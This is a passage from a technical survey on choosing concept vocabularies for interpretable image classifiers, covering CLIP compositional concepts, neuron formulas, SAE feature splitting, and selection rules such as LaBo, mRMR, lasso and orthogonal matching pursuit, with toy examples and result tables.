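Their theorem derives this pattern from the assumption that each combination, such as "red sphere", has its own vector, drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same spread in all d dimensions. The vector for "red" is the average over all red combinations, minus the average over all combinations. After this subtraction the colour vectors add up to zero, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. The dot product of a colour vector and a shape vector contains four terms of nearly equal size, two positive and two negative, which cancel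 when d is large.

The theorem supports the pattern of right angles, but the random vectors it assumes don't satisfy a corollary in the appendix, which is that the vector for a combination is approximately the sum of the vectors for its parts. Three colours and three shapes give nine combinations, which occupy eight dimensions after the overall average is subtracted. The colour and shape vectors together span only four of these dimensions, so on average the sum of the parts accounts for half of a combination's squared length. With ten colours and ten shapes, it accounts for 18%. The proof also assumes about equal numbers of images for every combination, which is rarely true of images of real birds.

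Stein and colleagues propose Compositional Concept Extraction, which finds concepts without labels by alternating between two steps. It first groups the images into clusters within a small subspace of CLIP's vectors and treats the centre of each cluster as a concept. It then adjusts the subspace to make the clusters tighter and further apart. Once the clusters stop changing, they should correspond to one attribute, such as colour. The method then removes that subspace from every image vector and looks for the next attribute in what is left, so concepts from different attributes are always at right angles. The user has to specify the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each and the size of the subspaces.

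On the coloured shapes, the discovered vectors had an average cosine of 0.992 with the reference vectors, against 0.745 for the best alternative. On photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, the figures were 0.770 and 0.719. In a more direct test, a linear model learned to recognise combinations, such as small white birds, from the scores of their parts. Its average precision on the birds was 0.648 with the new method, 0.663 with principal component analysis and 0.808 with the reference vectors. Keeping attributes at right angles evidently did not make the bird concepts combine better. In classification, the method did poorly with few concepts and overtook the other unsupervised methods only as the number grew.

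The method did find concepts that CUB has no label for. One was "birds in hands", and adding its vector to the "white birds" vector retrieved pictures of white birds in people's hands.

Adding scores is still different from requiring both concepts. Suppose one image shows both concepts weakly, with scores of 0.3 and 0.3, and another shows only the first, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Each score can separate the images that have its concept from those that don't, but the sum ranks the second image above the first. This contradicts an argument in the paper's appendix that if vectors at right angles each rank images perfectly for their own concept, their sum ranks images perfectly for the combination.

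Addition also can't bind attributes to objects. A red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere both give the same sum of the vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere". The problem did not arise in the tests with coloured shapes because each picture had one object. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations, such as "hot dog", have a meaning of their own, and that the method can't represent the order in which concepts combine.

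In a CBM that uses CLIP, adding the phrase "red breast with hooked beak" gives a linear head no new information if the phrase's score is just a weighted sum of the scores for its parts. The head still can't separate {A, D} from {B, C}, because the solution above works only if c4 is high for A alone. Before adding a compound phrase, an analyst can test how well a weighted sum of the part scores predicts the phrase's score. If the prediction is almost perfect, the phrase makes the explanation longer but adds little information.

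### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Logical formulas can express such combinations exactly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used them to describe single neurons of a scene classifier. Their method marks the pixels where a neuron's activation is in the top 0.5% over the whole dataset, then looks for a formula that marks nearly the same pixels. It measures the match by the IoU of the two sets of pixels. The search starts with single concepts from Broden, keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept and repeats.

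Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The relative improvement is large, but at an IoU of 0.099, only about a tenth of the pixels marked by either the formula or the neuron are marked by both.

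Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the meaningful neurons, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A strange compound can therefore indicate that the vocabulary lacks an atomic concept. Adding "vertical rails" would make this explanation shorter and clearer.

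Because these formulas work on pixels, AND can bind an attribute to an object. "White AND cat" marks only pixels that are both white and part of a cat, so a white wall behind a black cat doesn't count. The same operation fails for "red breast AND hooked beak", since no pixel belongs to both parts of the bird. Those two concepts have to be combined at the level of the whole image.

The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that calculates the highest IoU any extension of a formula could reach and discards the formula if that IoU is too low. With Broden's overlapping concepts, the usual search returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in a second and 39% in a third. The loss in fit was small, with a mean IoU of 0.073 instead of 0.077 for the affected neurons in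 the first network.

A formula's meaning could change more than its fit. One search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which also covers sinks that aren't white. Guaranteeing the best formula takes about 96 minutes per neuron on Broden, compared with two minutes for a search without that guarantee.

La Rosa and Gilpin usually limit formulas to three concepts because longer ones don't help readers. But a 2023 extension divides each neuron's activity into five ranges, each with its own formula. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) objects that this makes 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways, and argues for weighted sums instead. Weighted sums are faster to find and can use the strength of a neuron's response, but they can't express the reversals that made c4 necessary.

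*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a method that lets the user choose the level of detail. A segmentation model marks the pixels for any concept the user types in, without human labels. The user can supply separate lists for objects, parts and colours, and the search picks the concepts that best match each neuron. In a scene classifier, the mean IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079, compared with 0.070 using human labels, and for the weakest it was 0.212, compared with 0.219. If a formula looks wrong or clumsy, the user can add a concept and run the search again.

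### Features that split

When the concepts come from an SAE, training largely determines how specific they are. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. The sparsity penalty is one cause of this. Suppose the representation of an arch bridge image is the sum of a "bridge" direction and an "arch" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate features with values of 1 reconstruct it exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. A single "arch bridge" feature pointing halfway between them needs a value of √2 to do the same, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. If arch bridges are common and the SAE has a spare feature, training favours the compound concept.

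The two features that Rao and colleagues first named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, look like an example of splitting. Splitting can also make a general feature misleading. In the calculation above, the "bridge" feature is inactive for arch bridges because the compound feature has replaced it, so anyone who reads a zero as "no bridge" will be wrong about every arch bridge. Comparing SAEs of different sizes, or checking the general feature on images of each narrower kind, can reveal this problem.

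### Coarse concepts first, fine ones later

A vocabulary can include both general and specific concepts without presenting them all at once. Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Models arrange concepts in a tree instead of a flat list. The method builds the tree by averaging CLIP's image vectors for each class and repeatedly merging the most similar classes, which produces groups such as animals and vehicles. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts and a linear rule for choosing the next branch. The probability of a class is essentially the product of the probabilities along its path.

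For a photograph of a cat, the model used "facial markings" and "fur texture" to classify the image as an animal rather than a vehicle. It then used "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to rule out frogs, birds and deer, and "sensory whiskers" to separate cats from dogs and horses. A flat model with the same kind of vocabulary also activated "side doors" for the cat. The tree kept such concepts in the vehicle branch, but it still had several wordings for whiskers at different levels.

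With the same total number of concepts, the tree matched the accuracy of LaBo, the flat model built from language-model phrases, while using far fewer concepts for each class:

| Dataset | Total concepts | Accuracy, LaBo | Accuracy, tree | Concepts per class, LaBo | Concepts per class, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 90.9% | 91.6% | 57.7 | 6.9 |
| CUB | 400 | 65.1% | 65.7% | 357.9 | 109.3 |

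The figure of 6.9 can't include every concept on a path. Each branching point leads to at least two of the ten classes, so with 60 concepts in the tree, the average path must include at least 12. The reduction is probably real but smaller than the one in the table. For birds, more than a hundred concepts per class is still too many for a person to read.

Deeper trees give shorter lists at each step, but they lose accuracy when the total number of concepts is fixed. Each branching point then has fewer concepts, and an early mistake is hard to undo. If each of three decisions is right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time. Wang and Paschke therefore merge branching points that separate their classes poorly.

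The grouping matters too. On CUB, a tree with random groups reached 60.4%, compared with 65.8% for the one based on CLIP and 66.2% for one based on the weights of an ordinary classifier. But a grouping that works well for the classifier may not suit the reader. Lee and colleagues compare a zoological hierarchy with one extracted from a network, which grouped classes partly by typical background. They also point out that placing dogs and cats under "pet" makes it easier to infer that people may be nearby than a zoological grouping does.

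A tree can reduce the need for compound concepts, but only if its branches match the way the concepts interact. If A, B, C and D are separate classes, a tree with "red breast" at the root and "hooked beak" at the next level identifies every bird, and the analyst can combine A with D afterwards. If {A, D} and {B, C} are the only two classes, a Concept Flow Model has a single branching point with a linear rule, so it needs c4 just as a flat model does.

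## Selecting a subset by scoring relevance against redundancy

Even after cleaning, a pool usually has far more concepts than a person can read, and too many possible subsets to try them all. For example, there are roughly 10²⁸ ways to choose 32 of CUB's 112 attributes. Most methods therefore choose concepts greedily. They score every candidate, rewarding information about the classes and penalising repetition, then take the best one and repeat, without revisiting earlier choices.

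### Discriminability and coverage in LaBo

LaBo selects concepts separately for each class. For class y, it starts from the pool S of phrases that GPT-3 generated about that class and looks for the subset C of k phrases (50 by default) with the highest value of

F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum runs over the selected phrases c. The second runs over every phrase s in the pool. For each s, the maximum is the similarity φ between s and the selected phrase most similar to it, where φ is the cosine between their text vectors. Yang and colleagues tuned the weights α and β separately for each dataset and number of training images.

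D(c) is the discriminability of a phrase. The method averages the phrase's CLIP score over the training images of each class, then divides each average by the total so that the results add up to 1. If p(y|c) is the share that belongs to class y, then

D(c) = Σ p(y|c) · log p(y|c),

which is the entropy of the shares with its sign reversed. It is 0 if a single class has the whole score, and it falls to −log N if N classes have equal shares. In the toy table, with logarithms to base 2, "red breast with hooked beak" (c4) gets 0, "red breast" (c1), "red chest" (c2) and "hooked beak" (c3) get −1, and "has wings" (c5) gets −2.

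D therefore ranks c4 above "red breast", although c4 carries less information about the class (0.81 bits compared with 1), because D depends only on how certain the class is when the concept is present. Mutual information also depends on how certain the class is when the concept is absent, and a bird without c4 could still belong to any of three classes.

With real CLIP scores, the order can reverse, because a cosine rarely drops to 0 when a concept is absent. Suppose the average score is 0.3 for classes that have the concept and 0.2 for those that don't. "Red breast" then gets −1.971, c4 gets −1.975 and "has wings" gets −2. The differences are so small that the result depends heavily on α.

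D also doesn't depend on which class the phrase is meant for. If GPT-3 had wrongly listed c4 as a feature of bird D, c4 would still get the top score of 0 in that bird's pool, because it clearly indicates one class, A.

The second term, coverage, is meant to prevent repetition. All five toy concepts are true of bird A, so they could be its pool. Suppose the two wordings of "red breast" have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other, and each has 0.92 with c4 and 0.70 with "hooked beak". Suppose also that the similarity between "hooked beak" and c4 is 0.91, and that between "has wings" and each other concept is 0.60. The table gives the coverage each concept adds.

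| Concept | Added to an empty set | Added after c4 | Added after c4 and c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 "red breast" | 4.17 | 0.11 | – |
| c2 "red chest" | 4.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| c3 "hooked beak" | 3.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| c4 "red breast with hooked beak" | 4.35 | – | – |
| c5 "has wings" | 3.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Coverage alone would pick c4 and then "has wings", which adds the most because it resembles nothing already selected. With α and β both equal to 1 and the yes-or-no values of D, the order is c4, "red breast" (tied with "red chest") and "hooked beak". "Hooked beak" comes third because it adds 0.09 to coverage, while "red chest" adds only 0.05. With the graded scores, α would have to be about ten times β for "red breast" to rank second, ahead of "has wings".

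### Covering the pool does not mean covering the images

The coverage term compares phrases only with other phrases. If GPT-3 produced 200 phrases about a bird's habitat and three about its plumage, a subset needs many habitat phrases to score well. Leaving out a marking that GPT-3 never mentioned can't lower the score, even if the marking is visible in every photograph, so a subset can score well on coverage even when the pool is poor.

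For example, in LaBo's vocabulary for a dataset of flowers, two of the three concepts with the largest weights for "water lily" were its appearance in artworks of ponds and its botanical family. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's knowledge of these flowers was largely non-visual.

A selection rule can only choose from the concepts already in the pool. With a general list of 15,000 phrases and no training on CUB, the model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* correctly identified 36.3% of the birds, compared with 62.3% for CLIP without concepts. The paper suggests that the list may contain too few of the attributes that distinguish bird species.

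Yang and colleagues describe coverage as minimising the largest distance between the pool and the selection, but their formula adds up similarities, so it rewards good coverage on average. A phrase in the middle of 50 near-synonyms can add 0.1 for each of them, or 5 in total. A lone phrase about an unusual marking might add only 0.4, as "has wings" does in the example, and can easily be left out.

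### What the greedy guarantee covers

The table above also shows why greedy selection works well for this objective. "Red chest" adds 4.17 to an empty set, 0.11 once c4 is in, and 0.05 once "red breast" is in too. A function is submodular if gains always behave like this, so that a concept never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

F(A with c) − F(A) ≥ F(B with c) − F(B), whenever A is part of B.

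The discriminability term also meets this condition, because each phrase adds the same amount whatever else is in the set.

Yang and colleagues rely on a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. If F is submodular, starts at 0 and never decreases when a concept is added, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for k concepts. To see why, suppose the current set scores below the best set by some gap. Adding all k concepts in the best set would close the gap. Because a concept's gain never increases as the set grows, the gains from adding each of those k concepts alone to the current set must add up to at least the gap. At least one of them therefore closes at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does no worse. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

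LaBo's formula needs a small adjustment before the theorem applies, because D is never positive and adding a phrase can therefore lower F. Adding log N to every D (2 bits in the toy example) makes the values positive or zero. All the subsets being compared have k phrases, so their scores rise by the same amount and the best subset stays the best. The 63% guarantee then applies to the adjusted score.

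A high F doesn't guarantee high accuracy, and it doesn't measure repetition between classes, since LaBo handles each class separately. In the skin disease vocabulary, the three main concepts for melanoma included "dark brown or black in color", and those for melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles) included "dark brown or black color". Each selection may have been good for its own pool, but the shared feature hardly helps to tell melanoma from a mole.

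Yang and colleagues compared their objective with simpler rules on eleven datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Rule | 1 image per class | 16 images per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases from the class's pool | 59.2 | 78.3 | 85.1 |
| Phrases that match the class's images best | 54.6 | 77.3 | 84.9 |
| Coverage only | 59.7 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| Discriminability only | 61.0 | 77.9 | 85.3 |
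| Both terms | 63.0 | 79.1 | 85.7 |

Using both terms was best throughout, but with all the training images it beat random phrases by only about 0.6 points. With fifty phrases per class, even a random draw probably contains most of the useful features. Choosing the phrases that best match the class was worse than choosing at random in every column, presumably because the best matches repeat one another or fit similar classes equally well.

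The selected phrases were also harder for CLIP to recognise. Raters looked at the ten images that CLIP scored highest for each phrase and marked those that the phrase described. Over the eleven datasets, they marked 14.1% of the images for LaBo's phrases and 22.5% for random ones. On ImageNet alone, selection improved the figure. Yang and colleagues suggest that their objective favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP. Selecting phrases only for distinctive scores can apparently favour phrases whose scores don't match their meaning.

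### Minimum redundancy and maximum relevance

Chen and colleagues select from a single list for all classes, using a criterion that researchers had already applied to gene data in 2003. Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection (mRMR) takes the concept with the highest value of

I(c; y) − average of I(c; s) over the concepts s already selected,

where I is mutual information and y is the class. Unlike LaBo's coverage, the redundancy term depends on which images have the concepts, so it can detect two phrases that look unrelated but mark the same birds.

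In the toy example, "red breast", "red chest" and "hooked beak" tie for first place with 1 bit each. If "red breast" is selected first, the others score as follows.

| Concept | Relevance | Redundancy with c1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 "hooked beak" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c4 "red breast with hooked beak" | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| c2 "red chest" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c5 "has wings" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Hooked beak" scores highest, and the two selected concepts separate all four birds. Breaking the tie differently also gives a pair that separates them. Ranking by relevance alone could have selected "red breast" and "red chest", which don't distinguish A from B or C from D.

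The penalty weakens as the list grows because it is averaged over the selected concepts. At the third step, "red chest" shares 1 bit with "red breast" and nothing with "hooked beak", so its redundancy is 0.5. Its score rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as c4's, although it is still an exact copy of "red breast". With ten concepts selected, one the original and nine unrelated, an exact copy would have a penalty of 0.1. Using the largest overlap instead of the average would keep the penalty at 1.

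### A nested vocabulary for birds

A Matryoshka CBM uses an mRMR ranking to offer vocabularies of several sizes in one model. Chen and colleagues compute the ranking once, before training. A network then scores all the concepts, and separate linear heads predict the class from the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on. Training minimizes the sum of the errors of all the heads and the errors in the concept scores. Every head uses the earliest concepts, so they influence training most.

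The table gives accuracy on CUB and on LAD, a dataset with 256 attributes.

| Concepts used | CUB | LAD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.94% | 7.76% |
| 16 | 63.24% | 14.64% |
| 32 | 71.80% | 35.40% |
| 64 | 73.21% | 67.34% |
| 112 (CUB) or 128 (LAD) | 73.20% | 94.62% |
| 256 | – | 97.89% |

On CUB, the last 80 concepts add only 1.4 points, but on LAD a list of 32 is far too short. Attributes that overlap heavily on one dataset may be essential on another, so a good list size for one dataset won't necessarily suit another.

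Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, in principle enough to distinguish 200 species. Accuracy is much lower than this would allow, partly because the model misidentifies concepts. It gets 92.4% of the answers right for the first eight concepts, and if its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only 53% of the photographs. When the researchers replaced the predicted answers with the correct ones, accuracy rose to 88.7% with 16 concepts and 98.5% with 32. Most of the errors at 32 concepts therefore come from misidentifying the concepts rather than from which concepts were chosen.

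Chen and colleagues also trained the same model with the concepts in random order. They compared macro F1, the average across species of a score that combines the share of a species' images the model finds and the share of its predictions of that species that are right. With eight concepts, mRMR reached about 34% and the random order about 3%. The gap was nearly 40 points at 16 concepts and closed at all 112, because both models then had the same concepts.

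This comparison shows the value of ranking the concepts, but not of the redundancy term that is supposed to distinguish mRMR from a plain ranking. In the published order, the redundancy values never exceed 0.07, while the relevance values run from 0.16 to 0.69. Sorting by relevance alone would give six of the same first eight concepts and 30 of the 32 in the 32-concept head.

Relevance here also measures only how evenly a concept splits the images. After majority voting, every species has one fixed answer for each attribute, so a concept's mutual information with the species equals the concept's own entropy, which is highest when half the images have the concept. The ranking therefore begins with attributes that split the collection nearly in half. This is sensible, but ranking by relevance alone can select ten attributes that all make the same split.

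Ten of the first 32 entries name the same colour, orange, on different parts of the bird. "Primary colour: orange" is in 28th place with a redundancy of 0.057. This is an average over the 27 earlier concepts, so the total overlap is 1.54, more than twice the 0.59 of information that the attribute carries. Some of that total counts the same information repeatedly, but it still suggests that the attribute added little new information.

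The colour names look doubtful. The entropy of "Bill colour: orange" implies that the attribute is true of nearly half the images, which is implausible for these species. Black comes directly after orange in the dataset's list of attributes, so the printed names may be one place off. That wouldn't affect the accuracies or the repetition, but anyone using the ranking to choose words should check the names first.

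The ranking for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has a more serious problem because it includes the target. The task is to predict whether annotators labelled a face "attractive". Chen and colleagues describe the other attributes as the concepts, yet "attractive" is first in the published list. Once it is selected, every other concept's redundancy with it equals that concept's relevance to the class, because they are the same calculation, so all the remaining scores are exactly 0. "5 o'clock shadow" is second with a relevance of 0.002, probably because it comes first in the dataset. If the model used this list, the first correction gives it the answer, which would explain its nearly perfect accuracy after three corrections. These scores won't be very meaningful unless the target is removed from the candidate concepts.

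### Concepts that are informative only together

mRMR fails on the second toy task, separating birds A and D from B and C, for which a linear head needs c4 and both its parts. Each group has one red-breasted bird and one without a red breast, so "red breast" by itself has a relevance of 0. The same is true of "hooked beak". Only c4 has any relevance, 0.311 bits, so it goes in first. The next scores are:

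| Concept | Relevance | Redundancy with c4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c5 "has wings" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c1 "red breast" | 0 | 0.311 | −0.311 |
| c2 "red chest" | 0 | 0.311 | −0.311 |
| c3 "hooked beak" | 0 | 0.311 | −0.311 |

The method picks "has wings", which is true of every bird, before the two concepts it needs. If the tie at the third step is broken in favor of "red breast", the vocabulary still can't separate C from D. "Hooked beak" is picked only fourth, and a user who dropped all concepts with negative scores would never get it.

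This happens because each term in the formula involves only two variables, either a concept and the class or two concepts. As in the odd-or-even example, "red breast" and "hooked beak" determine the group only together, so the 1 bit they carry appears only when the calculation includes both concepts and the class. The formula then penalizes the parts for overlapping with c4, even though this overlap makes them useful, since they turn the single clue "A or not A" into a complete answer.

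Conditional mutual information, which measures what a concept adds to those already selected, gives a better order. After c4 is selected, 0.689 bits of uncertainty remain. "Red breast" removes 0.189 bits and "hooked beak" then removes the last 0.5, while "has wings" removes none. A greedy method using this score would select c4, c1 and c3, the three concepts the linear head needs.

But the 63% guarantee no longer holds for such a score. Submodularity requires that a concept's gain never increase as the set grows, whereas "hooked beak" adds nothing to an empty set and a full bit once "red breast" is in it. LaBo's guarantee holds only because its objective leaves out such joint effects. If c4 weren't in the pool, each of the four remaining concepts would score 0, so a greedy method would pick its first concept arbitrarily and might pick a wrong one.

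Joint scores are also difficult to estimate. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion, so most combinations never occur in a training set. Pairwise scores require only four counts per pair, which is a good practical reason to use them, provided one doesn't take a low score as proof that a concept is useless.

### Letting a trained model score the set

In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) avoid counting combinations by training a network to predict the class from any subset of concepts. During training, they hide a random selection of the concepts in each batch. The network receives the concept scores, with hidden ones set to 0, and a list of which concepts are hidden. Without that list, a hidden concept would look the same as an absent one.

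For each photograph, the method looks for the subset of concepts that makes the network's prediction most certain, meaning that its class probabilities have the lowest entropy. It can start with no concepts and add the best one at each step (forward selection), or start with all of them and remove the least useful one at each step (backward elimination).

In the second toy task, forward selection and backward elimination can choose different subsets. Forward selection takes c4 first, because no other concept is informative alone, and needs three concepts to identify the group. Backward elimination can drop "has wings", one of the two wordings of "red breast", and c4, and the remaining pair still determines the group. A linear head couldn't use this pair, but the network here has two hidden layers and could learn the combination.

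On CUB, Barker and colleagues treated the 112 attributes as 28 concepts, such as wing colour, each with several possible values. Backward elimination clearly beat forward selection. With six of the 28 concepts, backward elimination reached 76.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 75.3% with all of them.

However, six is the number of concepts per photograph, and these can differ between photographs. The full vocabulary has 28 concepts, and the model must score all of them before deciding which to leave out. Each concept stands for about four attributes on average, so the result is more comparable to Chen and colleagues' 24-attribute head, at 70.3%, than to their 8-attribute one. The two models differ in other ways too, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to the selection rules alone.

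Choosing concepts by certainty can also make an explanation one-sided. If five concepts suggest a crow and a sixth suggests a raven, removing the sixth makes the model more certain that the bird is a crow, even if it is not. The short explanation may leave out the evidence that would have made a reader doubt the classification.

Barker and colleagues tested whether people could choose the concepts themselves. Thirty participants, recruited online, each saw 30 bird photographs and ticked the concepts they thought relevant to the species. When several people judged the same photograph, their choices differed by 9.6 concepts on average. The researchers then ran the model on the ticked concepts, and it was less accurate than with the same number of randomly chosen ones. People often chose shape and bill length but seldom nape colour or the colour under the tail, which some found hard to understand.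 Expert birdwatchers might have done better. Still, this result suggests that the most informative concepts aren't necessarily the ones people find natural, which no score in this section takes into account.

### Which selection rule wins

The simplest alternative is to rank concepts by importance and ignore redundancy, as *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* does in the ablation mentioned earlier. Repetition would help explain why the important concepts lost their advantage over random ones as the vocabularies grew. In the toy example, a ranking by relevance could select "red breast" and "red chest", which together have a completeness of 0.33. A random pair does better on average, with a mean completeness of 0.57 over all ten possible pairs.

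Wang and Paschke compared five rules directly, each inside their tree of concepts. Their own rule fits a logistic regression that predicts the classes from the CLIP scores of all the candidates. It minimises

prediction error + λ · Σ|w|,

where the w's are the weights that connect concepts to classes. This penalty, known as the lasso, pushes many weights to exactly 0. The method adds up the absolute weights of each concept over all the classes and keeps the concepts with the largest totals.

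The regression needs no separate term for redundancy, since a near-copy of a concept with a large weight reduces the error very little. It also fits the weights of all the concepts jointly. On the second toy task, it can assign −1 to "red breast", −1 to "hooked beak", +2 to c4 and 0 to "has wings". Even if the two wordings of "red breast" split their weight equally, the three concepts with the largest absolute weights are c4, "hooked beak" and one of the two wordings, which is a correct choice.

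The other four rules choose concepts at random, by their similarity to the images, by how nearly orthogonal their text vectors are, or by LaBo's submodular objective. UCF101 is a dataset of human actions.

| Accuracy in percent | Lasso | Submodular | Similarity | Random | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26 | 87.18 | 83.79 | 81.25 | 79.31 |
| UCF101 | 85.44 | 83.29 | 80.85 | 81.79 | 77.51 |
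| CUB | 65.79 | 59.71 | 52.08 | 57.54 | 61.63 |

The lasso beats the next best rule by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on UCF101 and 4.2 on CUB. Similarity is worse than random on two of the three datasets, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' experiment. Orthogonality is the worst rule on CIFAR-10 and UCF101 but second best on CUB, possibly because a pool of bird descriptions has so many variants of the same colours and markings that selecting for variety alone helps considerably. In a mixed pool, the phrase least like the others may be irrelevant.

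These margins probably overstate the lasso's advantage. The lasso is the researchers' own rule, and it chooses concepts by fitting a linear classifier to the class labels, much as the finished model uses them. The tree may also be a poor fit for the submodular objective. In the paper's main experiments, the tree with lasso selection and the flat LaBo model with the same total number of concepts differed by less than a point on all three datasets.

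Accuracy is a weak test of the selected words. A flat CBM with 60 phrases that Wang and Paschke drew at random from a dictionary reached 89.2% on CIFAR-10, less than two points below LaBo. The choice of phrases mattered more on CUB, where random phrases reached 52.2% and LaBo reached 65.1%. For a small vocabulary and plenty of labelled images, the lasso has the best results of the five and can detect joint effects that mRMR misses. A person still needs to check the phrases it selects, because it keeps any phrase whose score improves the classification. The concepts that Wang and Paschke's model used to identify a Belted Kingfisher included "orange streaks", which the bird in the photograph didn't have, and "vocal sac", a feature of frogs.

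## Adding concepts where the current set fails, and deciding when to stop

An analyst can also use a classifier's errors to expand the vocabulary. The analyst fits a classifier to the concepts selected so far, finds the residual (the part of the correct output that those concepts leave unexplained), and adds the candidate that explains the most of it. This approach compares each candidate with all the selected concepts at once, whereas mRMR compares concepts in pairs.

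### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The procedure comes from signal processing, where Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad published orthogonal matching pursuit in 1993 as a way to approximate a signal vector with a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. At each step, the algorithm picks the dictionary vector whose dot product with the residual, the signal minus the current approximation, is largest, ignoring the sign. It then refits the weights of all the vectors picked so far by least squares and recomputes the residual.

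A least-squares fit leaves a residual at right angles to every entry in the fit. An exact copy of a selected entry therefore has a dot product of 0 with the residual, so the algorithm will not pick it over an entry with a nonzero dot product.

This score is related to the conditional mutual information that gave the right order in the second toy task, but it takes less computation. Information pursuit, a method from 1996, selects greedily by conditional mutual information itself, which takes a lot of computation. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) describes a later result that, under simplifying assumptions, information pursuit makes the same selections as a modified orthogonal matching pursuit. The modified version divides each candidate's dot product by the length of the part of the candidate that the selected entries can't reproduce.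 Models that used this shortcut did better on benchmarks than models that used the original method.

### Unnamed vectors that get names later

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a residual to CBMs in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*. Most projects generate a large pool of concepts and then delete some. Shang and colleagues object that the pool may lack a necessary concept, and that people who filter it without looking at the dataset may delete one that is needed.

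Res-CBM starts with a base vocabulary of general concepts and words that ConceptNet relates to the classes. It adds unnamed vectors in CLIP's embedding space and scores each image against them as if they were concepts. Each class score is the sum of the outputs of two linear heads, one for the named concepts and one for the unnamed vectors. Training makes two passes over each batch. The first trains only the head for the named concepts. The second keeps that head fixed and trains the unnamed vectors and their head to correct the remaining errors, so the vectors should mostly learn information that the named concepts don't provide.

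Res-CBM then translates the unnamed vectors into words, one at a time. It replaces an unnamed vector with a new one that starts near the average of the named concepts. Training moves this vector to reduce the classification error, with a penalty of

1 − average of its M highest cosine similarities to the candidate words,

which keeps it close to words in a bank of nouns and adjectives from Visual Genome. The vector finally takes the name of a nearby word. If the best word has a cosine of only 0.8 with the vector, 36% of the vector's squared length lies outside the word's direction, and whatever information was there may be lost.

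The process ends when no unnamed vectors remain, so the number of added concepts depends on how many unnamed vectors the analyst chose at the start. When Stammer and colleagues reimplemented Res-CBM, they followed its rule of thumb and set this number to twice the number of classes, up to 64. For CIFAR-10, this adds 20 concepts, whether or not the last ten correct any errors.

Another option is to keep the unnamed part permanently. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this in a model where correcting one concept also shifts related ones. It argues that the unnamed variables should be neither independent of the named concepts nor redundant with them, because independent variables won't change when a person corrects a concept and redundant ones add no information. This isn't always possible. In the toy table, if "red breast" is the only named concept, the missing information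 is about beaks, which is independent of "red breast". Permanent unnamed variables also leave part of every prediction unexplained.

### How AnyBottle selects concepts

AnyBottle, the October 2026 method from Stammer and colleagues, selects from the unnamed features of an SAE. The researchers first train a small neural network, the teacher, to classify images from the outputs of a fixed image encoder. They then look for a few SAE features that let a linear model, the student, reproduce the teacher's outputs. In the image experiments, the SAE has 8,192 features and runs on each image patch separately. A feature's score for the whole image is its highest activation across all patches.

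Each round of selection has five steps:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs by least squares, using the features selected so far and a constant. If C holds the feature scores (one row per image, plus a column of ones) and Y holds the teacher's outputs, the weights are W = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀY and the residual is R = Y − CW.
2. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals. In each one, find the "blind spots", which are patches that matter to the teacher's output but not to the student's.
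3. Collect the features that are most active in the blind spots and drop any that appear in fewer than three images. Rank the others by their average activation times log(1 + number of images), and keep the top 30.
4. Score each remaining feature j with

   sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / (‖cⱼ‖ + ε),

   where cⱼ lists the feature's scores on all the images, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Add the feature with the highest score.
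5. Retrain the student and measure its accuracy on validation images.

In the first round there is no student, so the method scores the whole pool against the teacher's outputs minus their averages. For four of the six image datasets, the researchers instead started with one feature per class, chosen by a simple heuristic.

An AI agent names the features only after they have been selected. It proposes a name for each one and can test it by generating or editing images, for example to check whether the feature responds to colour or shape. This is practical for a few dozen features but would not be for 8,192. The names still need checking. The agent named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activated it probably showed chainsaw handles.

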